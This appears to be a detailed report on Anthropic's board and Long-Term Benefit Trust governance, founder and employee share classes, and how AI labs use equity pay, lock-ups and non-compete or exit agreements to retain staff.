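### Who elects the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Shareholders fill three of them in a general vote, and the founders can win all three with the Class F share alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects the other four.

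The four directors appointed by the trust could, by voting together, dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if the other three directors and all seven founders objected. The founders could not vote him back in, because they fill only three seats. The trust could also replace any of its directors who refused to act. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, which makes an independent second opinion more likely.

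The trust has five positions. Existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Shareholders do not elect the trustees, so they are what Fried and Reiter call guardians.

Accounts differ on what the trust can do besides choosing directors. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but their main influence comes through the directors they choose. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block major decisions.

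According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, the company charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a change in ownership of most of the shares. The trust could then ask its directors to stop the action or replace them with people who would. This amounts to a veto only if the trust has a majority on the board and can act quickly.

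For several months of 2026, the trust's directors did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps, one of the four, stepped down in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected the other three, who were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. loops explains that under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The shareholders' directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors on most questions, with Dario Amodei breaking the tie. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would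 not normally have removed him.

Zinner reports that the final prospectus also requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats by itself, and it needs the fourth for a majority. How much this matters depends on who gives the approval and whether they would ever refuse it. A refusal during a dispute could leave the board split three to three.

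### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote it. If a majority of the founders still in the company cannot agree, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if 60 per cent of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60 per cent of the Class F votes do too.

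The share lapses after the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The table shows how these rules apply as the founders leave one at a time, assuming each remaining founder has one vote.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the Class F share | Who controls the general vote | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Founders | Trust 4, founders 3 |
| 6 | 4 | Founders, unless they split 3–3 | Trust 4, founders 3 |
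| 5 | 3 | Founders | Trust 4, founders 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Founders, unless they split 2–2 | Trust 4, founders 3 |
| 3 | 2 | Founders | Trust 4, founders 3 |
| 2, for up to 90 days | 2 | The two founders, if they agree | Trust 4, founders 3 |
| 2 or fewer, after 90 days | None | Class A shareholders | Trust 4, Class A shareholders 3 |

The first four departures concentrate the founders' power in fewer people without weakening it. Directing the majority vote takes four people when there are seven founders, but only two when there are three. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the remaining three, the two siblings could control the general vote. The fifth departure ends the arrangement unless the founders restore their number to three within 90 days.

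These departures are from the founders' company, and leaving it may not be the same as quitting a job at Anthropic. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the founders would keep control as long as three of them held a minimum number of shares (Business Standard's version, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). If the final terms use that test, a founder could quit Anthropic, or perhaps even join another lab, and still help direct the vote. The 90-day rule would then protect the company more against founders giving up their stake than against founders quitting their jobs, and a lab could lose nearly all its founders' knowledge without any change in formal control.

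Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. This slightly overstates the trust's power, since it has no authority over management, but its influence would grow. After the Class F share lapsed, the trust would still elect four directors, while the other three would depend on the votes of dispersed public shareholders. Amazon and Google would still have no votes on their Class N shares. A founder who had given away 80 per cent of their stock would have well under 1 per cent of the general vote.

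According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic published two irrevocable proxies with its filing that let its chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities. These extra votes add little while the founders have a majority. They would matter more if Class A shareholders decided the general vote and the proxies were still in force.

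### The 2023 design and its override

Anthropic created the trust and its Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The trust was to choose a growing number of directors, reaching a majority by 2027. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026.

The original design let a supermajority of shareholders overrule the trust, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Lawyers who worked on the design called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority would grow over time, partly because people would have more experience of the trust and partly because a company with more powerful technology would need a firmer commitment. The trust would therefore be easiest to overrule early on, when its mistakes were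 likely to do little harm.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that an AI model has partly checked against an earlier charter, lists two ways in which the trust's provisions could be amended before November 2025. One required 75 per cent of votes, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of particular groups of shares, including the founders'. The 75 per cent figure alone therefore does not show how safe the trust was, since a different coalition might have amended the provisions with fewer votes.

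loops found that by September 2026 the charter contained no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The listing moved power from investors to insiders. Under the 2023 design, a large enough group of stockholders could keep the trustees in check. After the listing, the largest outside investors hold non-voting stock, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's powers do not expire but can still be amended. Any override of the trust is now most likely to come from the people who work at Anthropic.

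### What employees vote on

Anthropic issues Class E shares to its employees but not to its co-founders. The shares pay nothing, so they give holders no financial reason to stay. Rijo reports that holders who go to work for a rival lose their shares.

Anthropic says these shares vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". The September report that Reuters relayed described the shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. None of these descriptions suggests that employees vote on products, pay or safety policy. Employees probably have little part in electing directors either, because the trust and the founders can together elect them all.

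Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would explain the other descriptions. The founders already have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to carry an ordinary majority decision alone. If they need the employees to change the trust, the charter must require a separate employee vote. Employees would then break a tie in the sense of deciding a dispute between the founders and the trustees. This is an inference from brief summaries, and the precise list of matters could be narrower. It is also unclear whether "overrule" covers reversing a particular decision or only amending the trust's powers.

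If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei, a power to reverse decisions might let founders and employees reinstate him at once. A power to amend would be slower, because they would first have to remove the trust's right to elect a majority of the board and then elect directors who would rehire him. Either power would give them a legal way to do roughly what OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave.

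An employee vote measures support more exactly than the signatures on a letter. It also lets directors learn what the staff want without anyone having to bluff about resigning or the company having to come close to collapse. But employees could still vote against the trust and threaten to leave en masse if they lost. Only those who actually joined a rival would give up their votes.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust protects against the founders acting alone. If the founders wanted to weaken it to release a dangerous model, employees who objected could refuse their consent, and they would know more about the model than most outsiders. The trust would offer much less protection if founders and employees agreed on a mistaken decision. Zarkesh's account of motivated reasoning at Anthropic makes that a realistic worry, since insiders could come to see a trustee who stood in their way as the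 real danger to the mission.

The best argument for allowing an override comes from Jesse Fried's example of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors, he told Fortune (2026), "could do whatever they wanted". Trustees who choose their own successors can become careless or eccentric, or misjudge a crisis, so someone has to be able to stop them. But Fried's concern is partly for investors, and an override held by founders and employees would help outside investors only if the insiders wanted the same thing.

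Someone who mainly fears reckless founders should want the override to be as difficult as possible, while someone who mainly fears bad trustees should want it to be usable. Giving employees the deciding vote is a compromise, and it works best if they judge independently of the founders. The OpenAI revolt gives some reason to doubt that they would, though its staff had to decide within days and without seeing the evidence.

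### Secrecy, vacancies and expertise

For three years the public could not see the trust's governing agreement. In October 2026 loops argued that a company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity should publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chose directors. On 22 October *The Wall Street Journal* was still calling the trust opaque.

Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its filing four days after the *Journal* article. This addresses much of the complaint about secrecy, although Anthropic did it only when it was selling shares. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts with suppliers, so outsiders still cannot see everything that might put pressure on the board. The trustees have begun to comment in public, at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which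 the company plans to publish annually. This shows only modest independence, because their commentary is part of the company's own report.

Vacancies are a more practical problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that two of the five trustee positions were open until Stubbs joined in October. With only three trustees in office, two could have chosen all the new ones. One position was still empty at the time of the final prospectus. Rushing an appointment could reasonably be considered worse, since a poor choice of trustee could affect the company for years. That argument is weaker for the empty board seat, because the trust needed that seat to have a majority.

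One of the vacancies also raises a question about independence. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left it to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and the rules aim to keep them free of any financial interest in it. But a trustee who might later want a job there has some reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing public suggests that this affected Cuéllar's conduct. A waiting period between serving on the trust and working for the company would remove the doubt about independence.

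Mowshowitz objects to the trustees' backgrounds, because he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The four trustees at the time of the filing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, an astrophysicist who advises the American government on defence and technology. None made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic originally listed it first among the fields trustees would come from.

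Anthropic replies that the trust needs a range of expertise. Anthropic (2026) presented Bernanke as someone who had studied economic crises and then managed one, experience that is relevant if AI disrupts employment. Trustees also spend much of their effort choosing directors, and people who have led large institutions may be good at that. For technical questions, trustees could hire advisers or consult Anthropic's researchers.

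This reply is stronger for ordinary years than for an emergency. If Amodei told the board that a model was safe to release and several researchers disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe, perhaps within days. An adviser they already knew and trusted would help, but a trustee who could question both sides directly would help more. They could appoint one to the empty fifth position.

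## Pay that rewards staying

An Anthropic employee who joins a rival gives up their Class E shares, which carry a vote but no money. The ordinary shares that labs use as pay are a much stronger reason to stay. A lab hands them over in instalments, usually over four years, and anyone who leaves forfeits the remaining instalments. Pay that a person forfeits by leaving is usually called golden handcuffs. A competitor may be willing to compensate a new hire for the pay they forfeited.

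### From the grant to the first sale

Equity pay begins with a grant, in which the company promises an employee a number of shares. Grants often come as stock units, which turn into shares, or options, which let the employee buy shares at a price fixed on the grant date. A stock unit is worth the full share price, while an option is worth only the rise in that price since the grant, so an option can end up worth nothing.

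Suppose a lab grants a researcher 40,000 stock units, worth $4 million at $100 a share. The researcher earns them over time, on a vesting schedule. Most schedules have begun with a cliff, an initial period when no shares vest. Under the usual one-year cliff, the first 25 per cent vests all at once, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains. A researcher who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, and one who leaves after 12 gets 10,000 shares. The rest vest over the next three years, at about 833 shares a month or 2,500 a quarter.

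Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, before reaching his vesting cliff. With monthly vesting and no cliff, the researcher in the example would have earned about 3,333 shares in four months, worth $333,000.

More of the original grant vests each month, so the researcher has less to lose by leaving. Labs therefore make refresh grants, which are new awards to existing staff with their own vesting schedules. If the lab grants another 10,000 units at the end of each year, each batch vesting over four years, the researcher has 32,500 unvested units at the end of year three, compared with 10,000 without the refresh grants.

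Vested shares normally belong to the employee for good, although until 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to cancel them. Vested equity can also keep people in their jobs, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Someone with options may have as little as 90 days after leaving to pay for the shares, and may owe tax on shares they can't sell yet. A tender offer provides a buyer, but only for the shares that staff are allowed to sell in it.

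A stock market listing eventually does the same for everyone, once the lock-up ends. A lock-up is an agreement by insiders not to sell their shares for a set time. The law firm Cooley's model wording for share prospectuses uses the standard period of 180 days. Former employees have to wait too, and employees who resign during the lock-up keep all their vested shares. So it delays departures only among people who need the cash before they can leave, for instance to start a company.

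Some labs also pay bonuses that employees must return if they leave too soon. An employee with a $1 million bonus repayable in full within a year would owe $1 million for leaving in month 11 and nothing for leaving in month 13. If the amount owed shrinks each month instead, the employee has no single date to wait for.

### The employee's comparison

An employee with an outside offer can compare what each choice would pay over the next four years. Let *U* be the value, at today's share price, of the unvested shares they would forfeit. Let *d* be the fraction they knock off because the shares may fall before they vest. *N* is the value of the equity and bonuses in the new offer, after a similar discount, and *B* is any extra payment that makes up for the forfeited shares. If both jobs pay the same salary and the employee expects no further grants, leaving pays better when

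*N* + *B* > (1 − *d*) × *U*

The table applies this to the researcher with 40,000 units, using a discount of 25 per cent and an outside offer worth $2 million.

| Time since the grant | Share price | Unvested value (*U*) | Value after the discount | Extra payment (*B*) a rival must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $100 | $3m | $2.25m | $0.25m |
| Three years | $100 | $1m | $0.75m | None |
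| One year | $1,000 | $30m | $22.5m | $20.5m |
| Three years | $1,000 | $10m | $7.5m | $5.5m |

At the original price, the grant is barely enough to keep the researcher after one year and not enough after three. The refresh grants would make it enough again, because 32,500 unvested units are worth about $2.44 million after the discount. A tenfold rise in the share price has a much larger effect, since even in year three a rival would have to add over $5.5 million to an offer that would otherwise have been more than enough.

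Some AI staff have seen much larger rises than that. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The offer price was more than 28 times that average.

The discount is a personal judgment, and it can be large. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth. If the researcher in the example thought half the value might disappear, the $30 million in the third row would count as $15 million. Fore's *Anthropic's potential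 $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei was reportedly worried that AI workers were putting money before the mission.

The table also holds the outside offer at $2 million while the lab's shares rise tenfold, but in a boom both would probably rise. The economist Paul Oyer argued in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004) that companies pay in shares partly because share prices tend to be high when competitors are hiring eagerly, so the pay keeps up with outside offers without a new negotiation. This works less well for a lab that falls behind, because its unvested shares lose value just as its competitors can offer more.

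Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which is already worth trillions of dollars and earns most of its money from other businesses, so even a great success in AI is unlikely to multiply the value of those shares tenfold. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former employees named stock in competitors that had not yet gone public as one of several reasons for the lab's recent departures.

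### What weakens the hold

A rival can buy out the loss. Hiring the researcher in the third row of the table would cost more than $20.5 million. Hiring 20 people in the same position would cost about $410 million, which a large technology company can afford, but hiring 500 would cost more than $10 billion. Unvested equity therefore protects a lab much better against losing its ordinary engineers to a rich competitor than against losing the few researchers the competitor wants most. The new employer will usually spread the payment over several years, which gives the researcher a similar financial reason to stay there.

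Tender offers and listings can encourage staff to stay or make it easier for them to leave. Before the first sale, staff may doubt that their shares will ever be worth real money. Regular sales reduce that doubt, so staff place more value on their unvested shares. An employee who expects to sell next spring may stay until then, but no longer has that reason to stay once the sale is over.

Large vested gains also reduce the effect of the next grant. At the original price, the researcher has $3 million in vested shares after three years, and a new $4 million grant would more than double that. After the tenfold rise, the vested shares are worth $30 million and the same grant adds only 13 per cent. The lab could offer ten times as much, but boards tend to set refresh grants in dollars, so each grant contains fewer shares as the price rises. The researcher, who has been earning $10 million a year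 in vesting shares, may then face a steep pay cut in year five.

People with that much money can afford to start a company, retire, take a badly paid job in safety research or resign in protest. A share sale that worries a lab's recruiters may therefore also make critics on its staff more independent.

### OpenAI's changes to its pay

OpenAI originally gave employees profit participation units instead of shares. The units vested over time and gave employees a claim on part of the company's capped future profits. The October 2025 conversion moved staff to ordinary shares.

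The company let employees turn some of this equity into cash long before any listing. A share sale was pending in November 2023, which gave staff one reason to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. It went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times higher. Sellers in 2025 needed to have held their shares for at least two years, which gave recent recruits a reason to keep theirs, but people who had already left could sell too.

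OpenAI also made special awards to people it feared losing. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the company had offered some researchers $2 million bonuses, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, when they considered joining Ilya Sutskever's new lab. Some had to stay only a year to keep the whole bonus. According to The Verge, OpenAI announced awards in August 2025 for about 1,000 research and engineering staff, ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. It spread the payments over two years, so recipients who left early would miss the later ones.

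OpenAI loosened the terms for new employees. It cut its cliff, the initial wait before any shares vest, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end the cliff entirely, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Despite that headline, employees would still earn their shares over time. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change in summer 2025.

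*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) relays the official reason from the *Journal* report, which was that recent recruits would take more risks if they no longer worried about losing their jobs before any shares had vested. Carta also suggests a commercial motive, that missing out on a top researcher may hurt OpenAI more than having someone leave after six months with a large sum. The change makes it easier for OpenAI to recruit people but harder to keep them in their first months, which is a sensible trade if competitors have already dropped their vesting cliffs.

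The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* put OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 at around $6 billion, nearly half its projected revenue. Paying staff in new shares uses no cash at first, but it reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own.

### Meta's offers of 2025 and the response

In summer 2025, Meta set out to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people could get such sums and that the offers included more than a signing bonus.

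Very large offers can attract people without keeping them. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted roughly $250 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch had refused a Meta package that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if the company's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta later in 2025, on terms that are not public, and left in 2026. Two other recruits to Meta's new unit returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to WIRED.

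Google changed its terms before Meta's campaign. In the same May 2025 article, Reuters reported that Google DeepMind had offered leading researchers packages worth $20 million a year, made extra equity grants outside the normal annual round, and cut the vesting period on some awards from four years to three. On a $4 million grant, the shorter schedule raises the amount vesting each year from $1 million to $1.33 million. But a researcher who leaves after year three forfeits nothing unless Google has made another grant. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that elite researchers gained from the competition of 2025.

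Dario Amodei, by contrast, said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said employees were staying anyway. Refusing to match offers may save money too, since matching every outside offer encourages staff to look for one.

Staying at Anthropic was hardly a financial sacrifice, though. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so the unvested shares of an employee who turned Meta down that summer roughly tripled in value within those six months. Those who stayed may have cared about the mission, expected the shares to rise further, or both, and we can't tell which from their decision to stay.

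### Anthropic's share sales and listing

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares before the company listed. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic would buy back shares at a $61.5 billion valuation from current and former employees with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to a fifth of their holding, with a limit of $2 million, so they would still have most of their shares after the sale.

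The November 2026 listing involved far larger sums. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). But at least 400 early employees held $100 million or more, while someone hired that autumn had mostly unvested stock granted at a high price. Unvested equity matters most for retention, and the amount varies just as widely between employees.

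That August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. The final terms let some staff sell sooner than a standard lock-up would and made others wait longer:

| When | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Non-founder directors, officers, current and former staff and consultants: up to 315 million shares |
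| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Up to 1.3 billion Class A and N shares, in four batches |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Another 1.7 billion shares |
| Rest of the following year | Further batches, roughly every two weeks after each set of results |

These figures come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which drew on an earlier version of the terms, reported that the first-day sales were capped at 10 per cent of the group's locked-up securities. Fore adds that non-founder staff may sell another 35 per cent after the results for 2026. At the offer price and before tax, an employee with an average holding could therefore sell about $4.4 million of stock on the first day and $15.4 million more in early 2027, if enough of it had vested.

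The main reason for staggering the dates is to protect investors, because selling many shares at once can push the price down. The schedule may also help retain staff. If everyone could sell on one day, hundreds of people might feel free to leave in the same week, and each would know that the others did too. Staggered sales spread that decision over many months. Anthropic's unvested shares still do more to keep people than the staggered dates do, because a person who leaves forfeits unvested shares but keeps locked-up ones.

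In early December 2026 it was still too soon to answer Palazzolo's question about whether newly rich staff would stay. Most staff could not yet sell most of their holdings, and anyone planning to cash out and leave had good reason to wait for the results.

### How many people stay

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It measured how many of a lab's recruits were still there after two years. These recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described them as people hired over the last two years, but most of those people could not yet have completed a second year.

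| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent loss per year | People hired for each one who left (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire counted Meta as a whole, because LinkedIn does not list its AI lab separately, and left out xAI as too new. People can be slow to update their profiles, which would make retention look better than it was. SignalFire also invests in start-ups and promotes its data to them as a recruiting aid, so it benefits from publishing striking findings about hiring. This is more a reason for caution about its explanations, such as Anthropic's "unique culture", than about its counts. The figures also predate Meta's offers of summer 2025, so they do not show how well each lab retained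 staff when those offers came.

The last column uses newer data from Zeki, a British company that in August 2026 compiled public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the final 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

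These ratios mix retention with growth. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20 although people left both at the same rate. Growth rates allow a rough correction. Zeki found that Anthropic's technical staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022. With 22 arrivals per departure, that implies about 7 departures a year for every 100 people there at the start. OpenAI's growth of 97 per cent implies about 21. Neither estimate is exact, because the growth rates are averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025. But the estimates are similar in size to SignalFire's figures and rank the two labs in the same order.

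A company can also look good or bad on these measures depending on the comparison. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (August 2025) reported another SignalFire count, in which two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left. That was the best ratio among the large technology companies, even though Meta's two-year retention was the lowest of the four in the table.

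None of these data show how much of the difference comes from pay. Anthropic's staff had fast-rising shares, a mission many believed in and a product that engineers liked. A lab that more than doubles every year also has many recent recruits, who have yet to earn most of their first grant. DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for leaving besides money, including low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab were suddenly told to build products.

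### Whether unvested equity keeps people

A better test uses a change in unvested equity that is unrelated to how employees feel about their jobs. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studies one such change. In the mid-2000s, a new American accounting rule was about to make companies record the cost of unvested options, and more than 700 companies avoided the expense by letting those options vest early. Their chief executives then had less to lose by leaving, and the rate at which they left voluntarily rose from 6 per cent to 19 per cent.

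That is a large effect, and the accounting rule gives fairly convincing evidence that the loss of unvested pay caused it. But many chief executives are near retirement, and few get frequent offers from competitors to replace the pay they would forfeit. AI lab researchers do get such offers, so unvested equity should be less effective at keeping them.

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied ordinary employees in *The Option to Quit*. After a company made a large grant of options across its workforce, fewer people left over the next few years. In the third year after the company adopted the plan, departures rose by about as much as the total earlier drop. Most of the people who had stayed because of the options seem to have been waiting for them to vest.

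No public study has measured the same effect at AI labs, where the sums are far larger and competitors are more willing to replace the pay people lose by leaving. If the pattern holds there, a big grant mainly delays departures. A delay of two or three years may be well worth the money, since it is long enough to train several generations of models. After that, the lab has to persuade employees who may already be rich to stay.

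## What law and contracts can do to keep people

Unvested shares make leaving expensive, but they cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival immediately. A non-compete clause can, because it bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Most staff at the American frontier labs can ignore such clauses because they work in California, where the law generally voids them.

### California's ban and the failed national one

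Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, whose wording dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains a person from "a lawful profession, trade, or business". In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints on employees. The main exception lets people who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete, so a founder who sells a lab can be bound by such a promise but its engineers cannot. Garden leave, a paid notice period during which a departing employee may not start work elsewhere, is also of little use in California because most employees there can quit without notice.

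Until 2024 an employer in California could put a void non-compete in a contract at little risk and hope that staff would obey it. Two state laws that took effect that January increased the risk. One bars employers from trying to enforce a void non-compete, wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and lets the employee sue for damages and legal costs. The other makes it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. Courts abroad need not follow California law, so a researcher in London cannot count on it.

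Labs also cannot simply agree not to hire from one another. The US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and other companies over such agreements in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their engineers.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, voted to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide. That August, before the rule took effect, a federal judge in Texas struck it down, finding that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The rule's defeat made little difference to the labs' Californian staff, whom state law already protected from non-competes.

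### Non-competes and garden leave in Britain

British courts will enforce a non-compete if the employer can show that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Many of these clauses would probably fail in court, but employees may obey them anyway because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs.

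In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some developers working on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had six-month non-competes and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. Some were paid while they waited. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Microsoft was a competitor that wanted to hire such people, but his account agrees with the report. Leading models change within months, so much of what a researcher knows can be out of date after a year away.

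On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to stop non-competes from preventing start-ups and growing companies from hiring the people they need. Ingham (2026) reports in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* that he did not give the law's scope or timetable, and that financial firms want the rules adjusted rather than non-competes banned. AI start-ups had been pressing for change. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Inherent Labs, founded by DeepMind alumni, had published an open letter a month earlier from 20 founders opposing non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

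Some versions of reform would do little for AI researchers. The Competition and Markets Authority, in its *CMA response to working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses*, favours banning non-competes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. A well-paid researcher would still have a non-compete under that plan, though perhaps a shorter one. Even after a complete ban, employers could use more garden leave instead, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. Employees would be better off because they are paid during garden leave, but a start-up would wait just as long for its new engineer. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods. The autumn Budget gave employers little further clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

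### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to control what departing staff said, though it could not control where its Californian staff went. It asked them to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The release also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. In an accompanying letter, OpenAI told them to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity, threatening to take back pay they had already earned. For many, this equity was most of their wealth.

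Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote online that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that he was embarrassed by it.

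Piper published a second article on 22 May, based on leaked documents. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day demand. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. These gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. The power to block sales mattered nearly as much as the power to cancel, because tender offers were the main way to turn the equity into cash. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant clauses, but it makes ignorance of them harder to excuse.

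The next day OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the clause, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. In June CNBC reported that the company had promised former staff the same access to share sales as current staff.

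OpenAI may well be right that it never cancelled anyone's equity. The threat could work even if it never cancelled any, because people who sign out of fear never find out whether the company would have acted. It is not known how many people stayed silent for this reason.

Other labs had similar terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

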